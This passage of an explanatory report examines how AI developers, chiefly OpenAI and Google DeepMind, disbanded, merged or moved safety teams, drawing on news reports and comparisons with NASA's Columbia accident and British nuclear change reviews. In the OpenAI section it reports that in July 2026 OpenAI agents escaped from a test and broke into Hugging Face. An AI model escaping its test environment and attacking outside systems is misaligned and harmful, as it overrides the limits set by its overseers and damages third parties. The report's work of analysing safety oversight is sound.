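There is better evidence that companies skip the reviews or do them too late. The forum says, without giving a figure, that "many" reviews in the British nuclear industry are still done retrospectively because senior managers do not understand the process or their role in it. HSE was already quoting condition 36 in 2003, so more than two decades of legal obligation have not solved the problem. A late review can still find a duty that no longer belongs to anyone, but by then the executives have announced the new structure and the people who understood the old one may have left. The forum recommends counting retrospective reviews as a sign of how well the process is working.

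Completed forms can also mislead. The forum warns that companies which treat compliance as an add-on to their normal business encourage a culture concerned with appearing compliant, which lets latent threats build up. Vaughan's account of NASA raises the same problem. ONR's guides advise inspectors to interview staff and check whether promised actions happened, which can partly guard against this.

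Even a conscientious review covers only the changes a company decides to make. The forum concedes that advance approval may be impossible when a key employee resigns with a short notice period. The safeguard then is to have an up-to-date baseline and successors who are already trained.

Another objection is that a fast-growing company that reorganizes every few months could spend much of its time on reviews. ONR has faced a similar problem with companies preparing to build nuclear plants, whose organizations develop rapidly. It accepts that they may not get their structure right the first time, and it wants their procedures to be flexible enough to help the organization develop. But it still expects those procedures to have been working for about 12 months before it decides whether to grant a licence.

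## What has happened to the safety teams at AI developers?

When journalists report that an AI developer has "disbanded" a safety team, any of four things may have happened. The company may have ended the team's work or moved it to other teams. The team may have lost its leader, or it may have lost authority, such as the power to delay a release or the right to be heard by the executives who decide. These changes often happen together, but any one can happen without the others. In the 30-person team example, every tester kept testing, but the company lost the person whose job was to advise on delaying a release.

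OpenAI has the longest public record of such changes.

### OpenAI's teams, 2023 to early 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and pledged it 20 percent of the company's compute. The team's leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Leike wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work more widely through its research organization, and it put another co-founder, John Schulman, in charge of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. Schulman left for Anthropic that August, according to the newsletter Obsolete, so the work had lost three leaders in about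 three months.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had also left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that staff focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) were "increasingly marginalized". AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Kokotajlo estimated that departures had cut the number of AGI safety staff from about 30 to 16. His concerns about the company's culture began before November 2023, when the board fired chief executive Sam Altman, Altman returned within days, and three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats. He said those events "sort of sealed the deal", but acknowledged that he had no access to what happened behind the scenes. His account is informed evidence of how the change felt to safety staff, but weaker evidence of what executives intended.

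The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, partly because of limits on what he could publish. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its members to other departments. Brundage wrote at the time that the team's economists would join OpenAI's chief economist, and that he was handing some projects to a new team called Mission Alignment.

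Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on September 25, 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and transferred its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and later left. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganization and said the staff were doing similar work elsewhere in the company.

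Mission Alignment and Superalignment did very different jobs, although TNW describes the first as the successor to the second. Superalignment did technical research, while Mission Alignment, according to Data Phoenix, explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public and checked that the company's operations were consistent with it. The end of Mission Alignment is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI was doing less technical safety research. It matters more for the projects that came from Brundage's team, which needed new owners twice in about 16 months. OpenAI has not said publicly who is responsible for them now.

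### The July 2026 merger

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations under one executive. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024, left the company. Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

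Chen's explanation was that safety work should be part of building new models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics said that safety staff who report to a research executive have less power to delay or block a product. The memo does not resolve this disagreement, because a reporting line does not show whether Glaese or Jain can refuse a launch. By TNW's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

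That month, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was the worst security incident in OpenAI's history, but the merger was not a response to it. Heidecke had announced his departure days before the attack, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinizes OpenAI's corporate structure.

Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left in August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The turnover extended beyond safety, with executives in charge of revenue and applications stepping down the same summer.

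### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as designing biological weapons, and worked on safeguards against them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. TNW based its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) on that report. On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW added the denial to its article and acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. At that point, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

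The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had assigned subjects such as biological risk and hacking to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI's spokesperson described separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Neither the newspaper nor the spokesperson said that the work had stopped. They disagree mainly about whether a group with a different leader for each subject is still one team. A membership list and an organization chart would do much to settle the question, but OpenAI has published neither.

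OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead its Preparedness team, but about five months later he left that role to study the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. He was at least the third person to head the team. In July 2024, OpenAI reassigned the first, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in early 2025 and took what he called an internship on a healthcare team.

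The dispersal also began long before the summer of 2026. When Obsolete asked about Candela's move in April 2025, a spokesperson said that several teams already shared the preparedness work. OpenAI had placed all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee led by Sandhini Agarwal. Many reports in August 2026 stressed that the team disappeared within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. The spokesperson's earlier statement makes the attack a less likely explanation for the change, though the attack may have affected the timing.

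OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave an explanation similar to Chen's. He said that more capable models needed stronger safeguards and that the new structure would integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply, according to a Financial Times report cited in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The company was also preparing for a stock market listing, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". TNW links the reorganization to that instruction, but offers no evidence that executives considered Preparedness a side quest.

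TNW's more serious objection is that no single team now evaluates a model as a whole. A model might look acceptable to the biology group and to the hacking group while the combination of its abilities is dangerous. But OpenAI's safety framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for combining the evidence and judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. If the group still works that way, splitting up the testers matters less. Not For Private Gain points out that a second framework, which OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and Europe, does not give the group this responsibility. The first framework remains in force, but violating it carries no comparable legal penalty.

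In August, after the reported breakup, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. Someone at the company could therefore still slow a model's development over a safety concern. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so the slowdown is weak evidence about how much influence former Preparedness staff have.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company later said the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has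 not said publicly what information was involved or which policies it says they broke.

All three worked on problems that directly affected OpenAI's releases. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can still detect misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Both also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang helped lead OpenAI's program on safety cases.

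Korbak, Balesni and Wang have given different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his post: "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said she had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

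These accounts overlap with OpenAI's more than the public argument suggests. Wang agrees that she opened the message, and Korbak agrees that he was in close contact with METR, but they dispute that this was misconduct. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, argued that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while the investigation was under way. The three also denied leaking a story about Astra to the press. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Without seeing the policies and the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule, applied a new rule to old conduct, or used a rule as a pretext.

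The three also warned that their dismissal would frighten colleagues and might give OpenAI an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI has not ended that work so far. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside organizations whose assessors would work inside the company. Many safety researchers objected that the program fell far short of the employee-level access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It is much harder to find out whether OpenAI's remaining staff now raise fewer concerns, because there is no record of the concerns people keep to themselves.

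### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

The clearest case of a company abolishing a team is Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped designers and engineers apply the company's responsible AI principles to products. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them into product groups, leaving about seven. It laid off the rest in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

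Schiffer and Newton obtained rare direct evidence of the reason, a recording of the October 2022 meeting at which an executive, John Montgomery, announced the first change. Montgomery told the team Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined because the pressure had not changed. He also said the work was shifting toward the product teams and would not disappear.

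Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI. In May 2023 it put that number at nearly 350, of whom 129 did the work full time. But former members of the ethics and society team argued that the company had lost the people who turned general rules into design changes. The total doesn't show whether anyone was still doing that work.

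Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information first reported. The team, formed in 2019, worked on problems such as bias in the company's AI systems. Most of its members joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said the change would help it scale up responsible AI work, which the staff would continue to support across the company. Business Insider had reported earlier that layoffs had badly depleted the team, and that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before it could put its ideas into practice. If so, the breakup took away little authority. Google has also moved safety staff, and Meta did so again later, but mostly while merging or rearranging whole research divisions.

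### xAI and Anthropic

xAI has disclosed little about its safety staff, so most of the record consists of departures. In January 2026, users were getting its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualized images of real people. CNN reported that three people had left the company's small safety team in the preceding weeks, including the head of product safety. The next month, a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI. Elon Musk responded to such criticism by writing that safety was everyone's job there, and disparaged separate safety departments as powerless.

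The former employee who said xAI lacked a strong safety team was anonymous and may have had grievances, but Musk defended not having one in his reply and did not really dispute the claim. xAI published a safety framework in August 2025, so somebody was doing at least some of the work. Without figures for the team before and after the departures, outsiders can't tell whether xAI abolished duties, moved them or failed to replace the people who left.

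The documented changes at Anthropic are mostly additions. Former OpenAI employees founded the company, and it has since gained staff who left OpenAI. Leike joined in May 2024 to lead a new team on some of the same problems as Superalignment, so part of that program moved to a competitor. In March 2026, Anthropic combined its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, with its economic and social research groups to form the Anthropic Institute. The company said it was expanding all three groups.

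Safety staff have left Anthropic as well. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards against misuse, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. NPR reported that another researcher resigned later that year and issued dire warnings about where AI was heading, partly in response to the attack on Hugging Face. Neither resignation shows that Anthropic abolished or moved any work. The evidence that its teams have grown comes largely from the company, which benefits from a reputation for caution.

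### Which teams lost authority?

| Case | Work abolished? | Work moved? | Leader lost? | Authority lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment, 2024 | Ended as a single program | Yes | Yes, both | Unclear |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness, 2024 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment, 2026 | OpenAI says no | Yes | Reassigned, later left | Unclear |
| OpenAI, merger with research, July 2026 | No evidence | New reporting line | Yes | Disputed |
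| OpenAI, Preparedness, July 2026 | No | Yes | Reassigned | Unclear |
| OpenAI, dismissals, October 2026 | No evidence | No evidence | No | Disputed |
| Microsoft, ethics and society, 2022–2023 | Partly | Mostly | Unclear | Yes |
| Meta, Responsible AI, 2023 | Meta says no | Yes | Unclear | Had little |
| xAI, safety staff, 2025–2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Former employee suggests so |
| Anthropic, several teams, 2024–2026 | No evidence | Some teams combined | One team's | No evidence |

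Companies often reassign work and lose leaders, and they may have good reasons for either. At OpenAI, the frequency of these changes is more worrying than any single one. Preparedness had at least three heads in under three years, and the safety systems group has had three since 2024. As at Texas City, leaders who change this often may leave before the effects of their decisions appear. The risk is clearest for a head of preparedness who stays five months, though there is no public evidence that any leader's early departure has had this result.

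A change in a safety team's authority is the hardest of the four changes to observe, and it may matter most for an organizational accident. A company can keep all its testers and still ignore them. News reports mostly cover titles and reporting lines, but judging a team's authority requires knowing what happens when someone objects to a launch.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, can require safeguards and stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its questions had delayed models on other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. This testimony is better evidence of authority than any organization chart, but the committee's members are part-time directors who depend on employees to bring them problems. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that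 the committee has its own staff. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, or whether the warnings behind those delays came from a team that it has since broken up.

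## What happens to safety work when whole AI research divisions are merged or moved?

OpenAI mostly changed its safety teams one at a time. Google has merged and moved whole research divisions, and the people who review and test its models have changed departments in the process. In 2024 it moved one group closer to the engineers who build its models, and in 2026 it decided to move a similar group away from them.

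### Google Brain and DeepMind

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought the laboratory in 2014 but let it keep considerable independence. Google also had a separate AI group, Google Brain, inside its own research division. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged the two as Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge.

Google said the merger was meant to speed up progress and to build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Fortune (2023) described it as the company's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, moved out of management.

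Little public evidence shows how the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind affected the people who tested models. Later that year, the British government asked the new laboratory, Google DeepMind, to explain its approach to seven areas of safety, and it answered in *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). The joint answer suggests that the two groups had begun to agree on common rules, but it doesn't show that their staff tested models in the same way.

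The merged laboratory also had to turn research into products. PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, summarizing a Bloomberg report, cites two anonymous sources who said the pressure had begun to cause fatigue. Hassabis said on the record that he was learning more about launching products, while Google's product teams were learning to handle technology that could behave strangely.

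### Two moves in early 2024

A different group, Responsible Innovation, checked projects across Google against the AI Principles, a list of ethical commitments the company published in 2018. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that the company had recently moved the group into its compliance office for "more centralized governance". The company then carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, more than double the previous number, according to its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023).

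In early 2024, Google split its responsible AI innovation team. The team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly, and 90 percent of the staff moved to the trust and safety team, part of the global affairs division (Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*). Google said the work would continue, but it was unclear how the reviews would be done.

Most teams had never been required to consult Responsible Innovation, although Gennai encouraged them to come early. Voluntary review depended on people knowing whom to ask and thinking it worthwhile, so the group was more vulnerable to a reorganization than it would have been if review were compulsory. Still, there is no public evidence that a project escaped review because of the split.

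Google announced a larger change that April. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that all teams building AI models would now work in Google DeepMind. The Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move there too, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said these moves and the earlier transfers to trust and safety created clearer responsibility and accountability.

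Google had just paused image generation in Gemini, its main family of AI models, after Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. Testers who work beside the engineers might catch such a problem earlier. But Pichai's memo did not mention the Gemini failure or offer evidence that distance between testers and engineers had caused it.

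According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), by February 2026 a launch review forum inside Google DeepMind approved new models, while separate expert reviews covered the many products built with them.

### The change of leadership in August 2026

Hassabis began to share control of Gemini more than a year before he gave it up. In June 2025, Pichai appointed Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, as chief AI architect for all of Google. Kavukcuoglu reported to Pichai in the new job and to Hassabis in the old one (Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025)). According to CTech, four sources told Reuters that some DeepMind leaders then lost influence.

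At a town hall meeting in April 2026, Google co-founder Sergey Brin also urged hundreds of staff to move faster, according to an anonymous source in Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026).

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis handed over daily operations and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, without the title of chief executive. Dean announced the same day that he was leaving to start a company with several senior colleagues. Google said Dean's departure and the leadership change at DeepMind were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*.

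Kavukcuoglu now runs Gemini development, advanced research and the teams responsible for the Gemini app. The memos from Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, do not mention safety testing, and Pichai's memo stresses the need to accelerate. Kavukcuoglu wrote that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, but that his primary focus was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)). Companies write such memos to reassure staff and investors, so the omission is weak evidence about how the testers will fare. The memos do show that the executive in charge of developing the models is also responsible for getting them to customers.

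Five days later, Fortune published *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), an investigation into the laboratory's problems. The evidence is stronger for the missed deadlines than for burnout.

Google announced in May that it would release its next major model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in early August. Nolan counts three missed deadlines but gives dates for only two. A Google spokesperson said the model was in testing and acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, said Google's strongest released model was then behind those of several competitors.

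The account of burnout comes from three current engineers and one former employee, all anonymous. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said people burn out under constant pressure. The engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding. One of them and the former employee said Hassabis had been a distant leader even before the change. Another engineer said Google's usual response to poor performance was "a huge reorg".

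Google disputed parts of this, saying that Hassabis was present and covered both London and California, that Google DeepMind would keep its research autonomy, and that researchers had publicly expressed excitement about their work. Four people are too few to represent the whole laboratory, but all four agreed that morale had suffered.

Nolan's article is good evidence of production pressure, but it does not report that anyone skipped or shortened a safety test. A missed deadline can even mean that a company refused to release a model before it was ready. The article does report one loss of safety expertise. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June and publicly gave Google's deal with the Pentagon as the reason, so the reorganization did not cause his departure.

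### The transfer to global affairs

In late August 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move about 90 "AI responsibility" staff from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. According to Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), the reporter, Erin Woo, had seen the internal email announcing the move. Google planned the transfer for early September (DIGITIMES, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, 2026).

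Of all Google's reorganizations, this one most clearly affected people who test models. The group's work included testing for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying chatbots' psychological effects on users. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that staff feared the move would compromise the independence of their research. They also expected to lose access to the work of Gemini's developers, which would make it harder to know what to test for. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused.

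Google replied that many of its teams worked on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This explanation is plausible because most of Responsible Innovation had moved to the same division in 2024. But that April, Google had given nearly the opposite reason for moving other responsibility staff.

| Date | Who moved | Destination | Google's reason |
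|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Compliance office | More centralized governance |
| Early 2024 | 90% of Responsible Innovation | Trust and safety, in global affairs | Putting the team at the center of trust and safety work |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams from Google Research | Google DeepMind | Being closer to where models are built |
| September 2026 (planned) | About 90 AI responsibility staff from Google DeepMind | Global affairs | Bringing responsibility teams closer together |

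Testers can benefit from being close to one another and to developers, but a company may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Google did not explain in its statement why the reason it gave in 2024 no longer applied.

Moving the testers to global affairs could both strengthen and weaken their independence. They would no longer work under the executive responsible for delivering Gemini, which could make it easier to report bad results. However, global affairs represents Google to governments, so its managers might prefer results that make the company look safe.

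Access is the more immediate problem. If Google DeepMind's forum still approves new models, the testers and the people who use their results will now belong to different divisions. That could work if the testers have a guaranteed place in the forum and can examine models while engineers are still training them. Otherwise, they might receive a model only when it is nearly finished and after its launch date has been set.

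All the public accounts of this dispute go back to The Wall Street Journal's report. It drew on internal documents, which makes the transfer and the objections credible, but the objections were predictions staff made before the move, so they are not evidence that testing became worse afterward. Refusing the transfer requests could also have had an innocent purpose, since a testing team that loses members one by one may soon be unable to do its job.

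### Meta and SpaceX

Meta reorganized even more often in 2025. That summer it gathered its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. The division included FAIR, Meta's long-established research laboratory. In August, Meta split the division into four groups, and in October it cut about 600 of the division's jobs. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure groups but spared TBD Lab, the new group developing Meta's most advanced models.

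Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision. That might make it clearer who is responsible for a model, but it could also give fewer people a chance to object. The number of jobs lost in each group is not enough to judge the effect on safety work, because it does not show how many of those people tested models.

In the same month, Meta also cut jobs in another part of the company, among staff who reviewed products for privacy and other risks, as it replaced much of their manual work with automated checks. These cuts are the clearest evidence about reviewers at Meta, but we can learn little from them about tests for dangerous abilities, because the staff mainly checked that products met the company's legal obligations.

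Elon Musk's SpaceX acquired his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. xAI had absorbed his social network, X, the year before. CNN reported in January that people had left xAI's small safety team. The acquisition is unlikely to have caused those departures, since they came before it. It also did not automatically replace the people who left, because engineers who can prevent a launch pad explosion do not necessarily know how to test whether a chatbot will produce sexualized images of real people.

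### Hazards peculiar to mergers

Mergers add to the ways a company can weaken its safety work. For example, BP dismantled Amoco's central safety organization after the two companies merged. The public record contains signs of several such hazards at AI developers, but no confirmed case in which one led to a missed test or an unsafe release.

A merger can leave an organization with two sets of safety rules. Suppose one laboratory tests every new model for help with biological weapons, while the other tests only its largest models. After they merge, a team training a medium-sized model could skip the test and believe it had complied. Google's reports show that in 2023 some product divisions, such as Google Cloud, had their own specialized reviews alongside the central ones, but Google presented these as a deliberate way to suit different products. A conflict between the old rules of Brain and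 DeepMind is only an inference from their having been separate organizations.

A merger can also leave two people responsible for the same duty, or no one. If two laboratories each have someone who monitors released models for misuse, managers may reasonably decide that one person is enough, but each person may then assume that the other will continue. The closest documented example at Google is the uncertainty over who would carry out AI Principles reviews after the 2024 split. It may have lasted only a few weeks.

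A reorganization can reassign staff more easily than it can preserve their working relationships. A tester who knows Gemini's engineers may hear over lunch that they have changed how a model uses software tools, and run a new test before anyone files a request. A tester in another division has to wait for the request or already know what to ask. The responsibility staff predicted this kind of loss in 2026. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had also lost several senior people that summer, including Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer, who went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who went to Anthropic. The effect of these departures on testing is not well documented.

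Finally, a merger takes up the time of the people who run it. They have to settle reporting lines, keep valuable employees from leaving and answer questions about who has lost power. The day after the August 2026 announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu both took part in a meeting for the whole laboratory. The dispute over power also needed attention. A dozen people familiar with the company, including current and former staff, described control moving from London to California, according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside*, but Google denied that power was shifting. None of this proves that executives neglected safety. Investigators in the Nimrod case had testimony from people who said that reorganization had distracted them, but there is no comparable testimony from Google's safety managers.

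The timing may have made these hazards worse. Within about a month, Google changed the laboratory's leader, lost its chief scientist and planned to transfer 90 responsibility staff, while trying to finish a late model. A review like those British nuclear operators carry out would consider these changes together. Each might look manageable alone, but a new leader would have less time to notice problems with the transfer, and the people who understood the old arrangements might already have left.

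### The case for merging

Mergers can also remove hazards. If two laboratories each train large models, scarce specialists in areas such as biological weapons have to divide their time between testing both sets. Pichai argued in 2024 that consolidation would put the most compute-intensive work in one place and give product groups a single point of access to the models. This could also help testers, because they would have fewer models to examine and a serious problem found in one could be fixed before it reached dozens of products.

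Google's record gives this argument some support because, whatever confusion the 2023 merger caused, the company was running a substantial testing program two years later. Google reported that Gemini 3, released in November 2025, went through the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model to date. Outside testers included the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people. Google also published a report explaining why it considered the model safe to release. One of its red teams completed more than 350 exercises in 2025.

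It's harder to know how much the merger contributed to these improvements. The descriptions of the work are Google's own, and competitors expanded their testing over the same period without combining two laboratories. More capable models needed more tests whatever the company's structure. The evidence that responsibility became clearer is stronger, because by 2026 Google could name the forum that approved its models.

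A merger usually disrupts work at first, while people learn new roles and rebuild relationships, and the company benefits only if the new structure lasts. The arrangement that Pichai announced in April 2024 lasted about 28 months before Google decided to move responsibility staff out of the laboratory. That was long enough to compare how soon testers saw new models, how many problems they found and how often developers acted on their findings, before and after the testers moved closer to the developers. Such a comparison would be much better evidence for or against the 2026 transfer than Google's stated reasons for either move.

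## Should safety staff be independent or work inside the teams that build the product?

Google moved some responsibility staff closer to its model developers in 2024 and decided to move others away in 2026. NASA struggled with the same choice for decades. On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. Foam insulation had fallen off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave NASA's culture and structure as much weight as the foam. One of its main criticisms was about who paid the safety staff.

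Independent safety staff have a reporting line, budget and authority that do not depend on the managers responsible for delivery. Embedded safety staff work in, and report to, the teams that build or ship the product. NASA's headquarters safety office looked independent, but most of the people who checked the shuttle relied on the shuttle program for their funding.

### What the Columbia investigators found

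The shuttle program had been shrinking for a decade. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that its workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002 and that its budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power. NASA's budget as a whole lost 13 percent. In 1994, Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA for most of this period, dismissed warnings that budget cuts would affect shuttle safety as "a bunch of crap". In running the agency, he drew on a management theory that internal checks and balances could be counterproductive and that the people doing the work should answer for its quality.

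NASA's field centers employed the safety staff, but the shuttle program paid for their work and could decide how much checking to buy. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four safety roles across the center, the program and headquarters. Before each launch, he ran a safety review for headquarters in which he assessed his own work.

During Columbia's last flight, safety staff attended the relevant meetings but said very little. Managers refused engineers' requests for photographs of the wing, so the engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous without the evidence they needed. The accident investigation board blamed the safety staff's silence on a lack of skills and resources independent of the program. The silence is well documented, but its cause is harder to establish, because safety staff without their own analysts might have kept quiet even if the program had not paid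 them.

A reorganization also weakened the analysis of the damage. Boeing, a contractor, was moving the work of predicting debris damage from California to Houston. In October 2002, the shuttle program did the kind of advance review that British nuclear regulators require. It predicted that the move would make missions more dangerous through the end of 2003, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. The review had identified the right danger, but NASA and its main contractor did not fully carry out their transition plan, and the new engineers' training was uneven. Columbia's flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from California. They used a computer model on debris 400 times larger than anything it was designed for, and nobody called the people who might have warned them.

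NASA had also received plenty of advice about making its safety staff independent. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission told it to create a safety office independent of its other programs. NASA created the office but left much of the safety staff's funding with the programs and centers. In 1990, government auditors found that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organization. In 2002, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed that every launch require "three keys", held by NASA, its contractor and an independent safety group, so that any of them could stop it.

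The board considered the three keys imperfect but agreed that someone independent needed the power to stop a flight. Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal quoted board member Stephen Turcotte's summary of the principle, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board recommended a technical authority that would set engineering standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to fly. Only this authority could waive a standard. It would be funded directly by headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

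The board also found that NASA's system safety specialists were too far from mainstream engineering to have much influence on design. It wanted engineers with deep technical knowledge to be responsible for the standards, so that safety did not depend on inspections at the end.

### What NASA built

NASA first gave the new authority to individual experts, each responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, or for an engineering discipline. Their funding came from a central pool, and they did not report to program managers. They had the same authority as a program manager on questions of human safety, and headquarters settled disputes.

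This arrangement did not last long. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, moved the authority to the engineering departments at NASA's centers, which were outside the programs' chain of command. The system he described in 2006 came close to the three keys, because three parties had to certify a flight. The technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough to make the flight safe, the program manager certified that the program had met them, and safety staff certified that the manager had complied.

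In the summer of 2005, seven members of the group that monitored NASA's preparations to fly again recorded their concerns in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They accepted that many improvements were real but found that schedule pressure had returned almost immediately. They listed 15 successive dates for the next launch, none more than a year away when NASA set it. Staff repeatedly said they would have chosen different solutions had they known the shuttle would stay on the ground for two years. When a senior program manager said at a design review that certifying each item was no longer important, nobody in the room objected.

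The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, a new body of independent experts, also had limited power. Ralph Roe of the center formally asked for a pause so that the center could evaluate computer models the program was developing to predict damage. NASA ignored the request, and the center later managed only limited reviews. Crippen and colleagues wrote that more people were now talking, "but not many more were listening".

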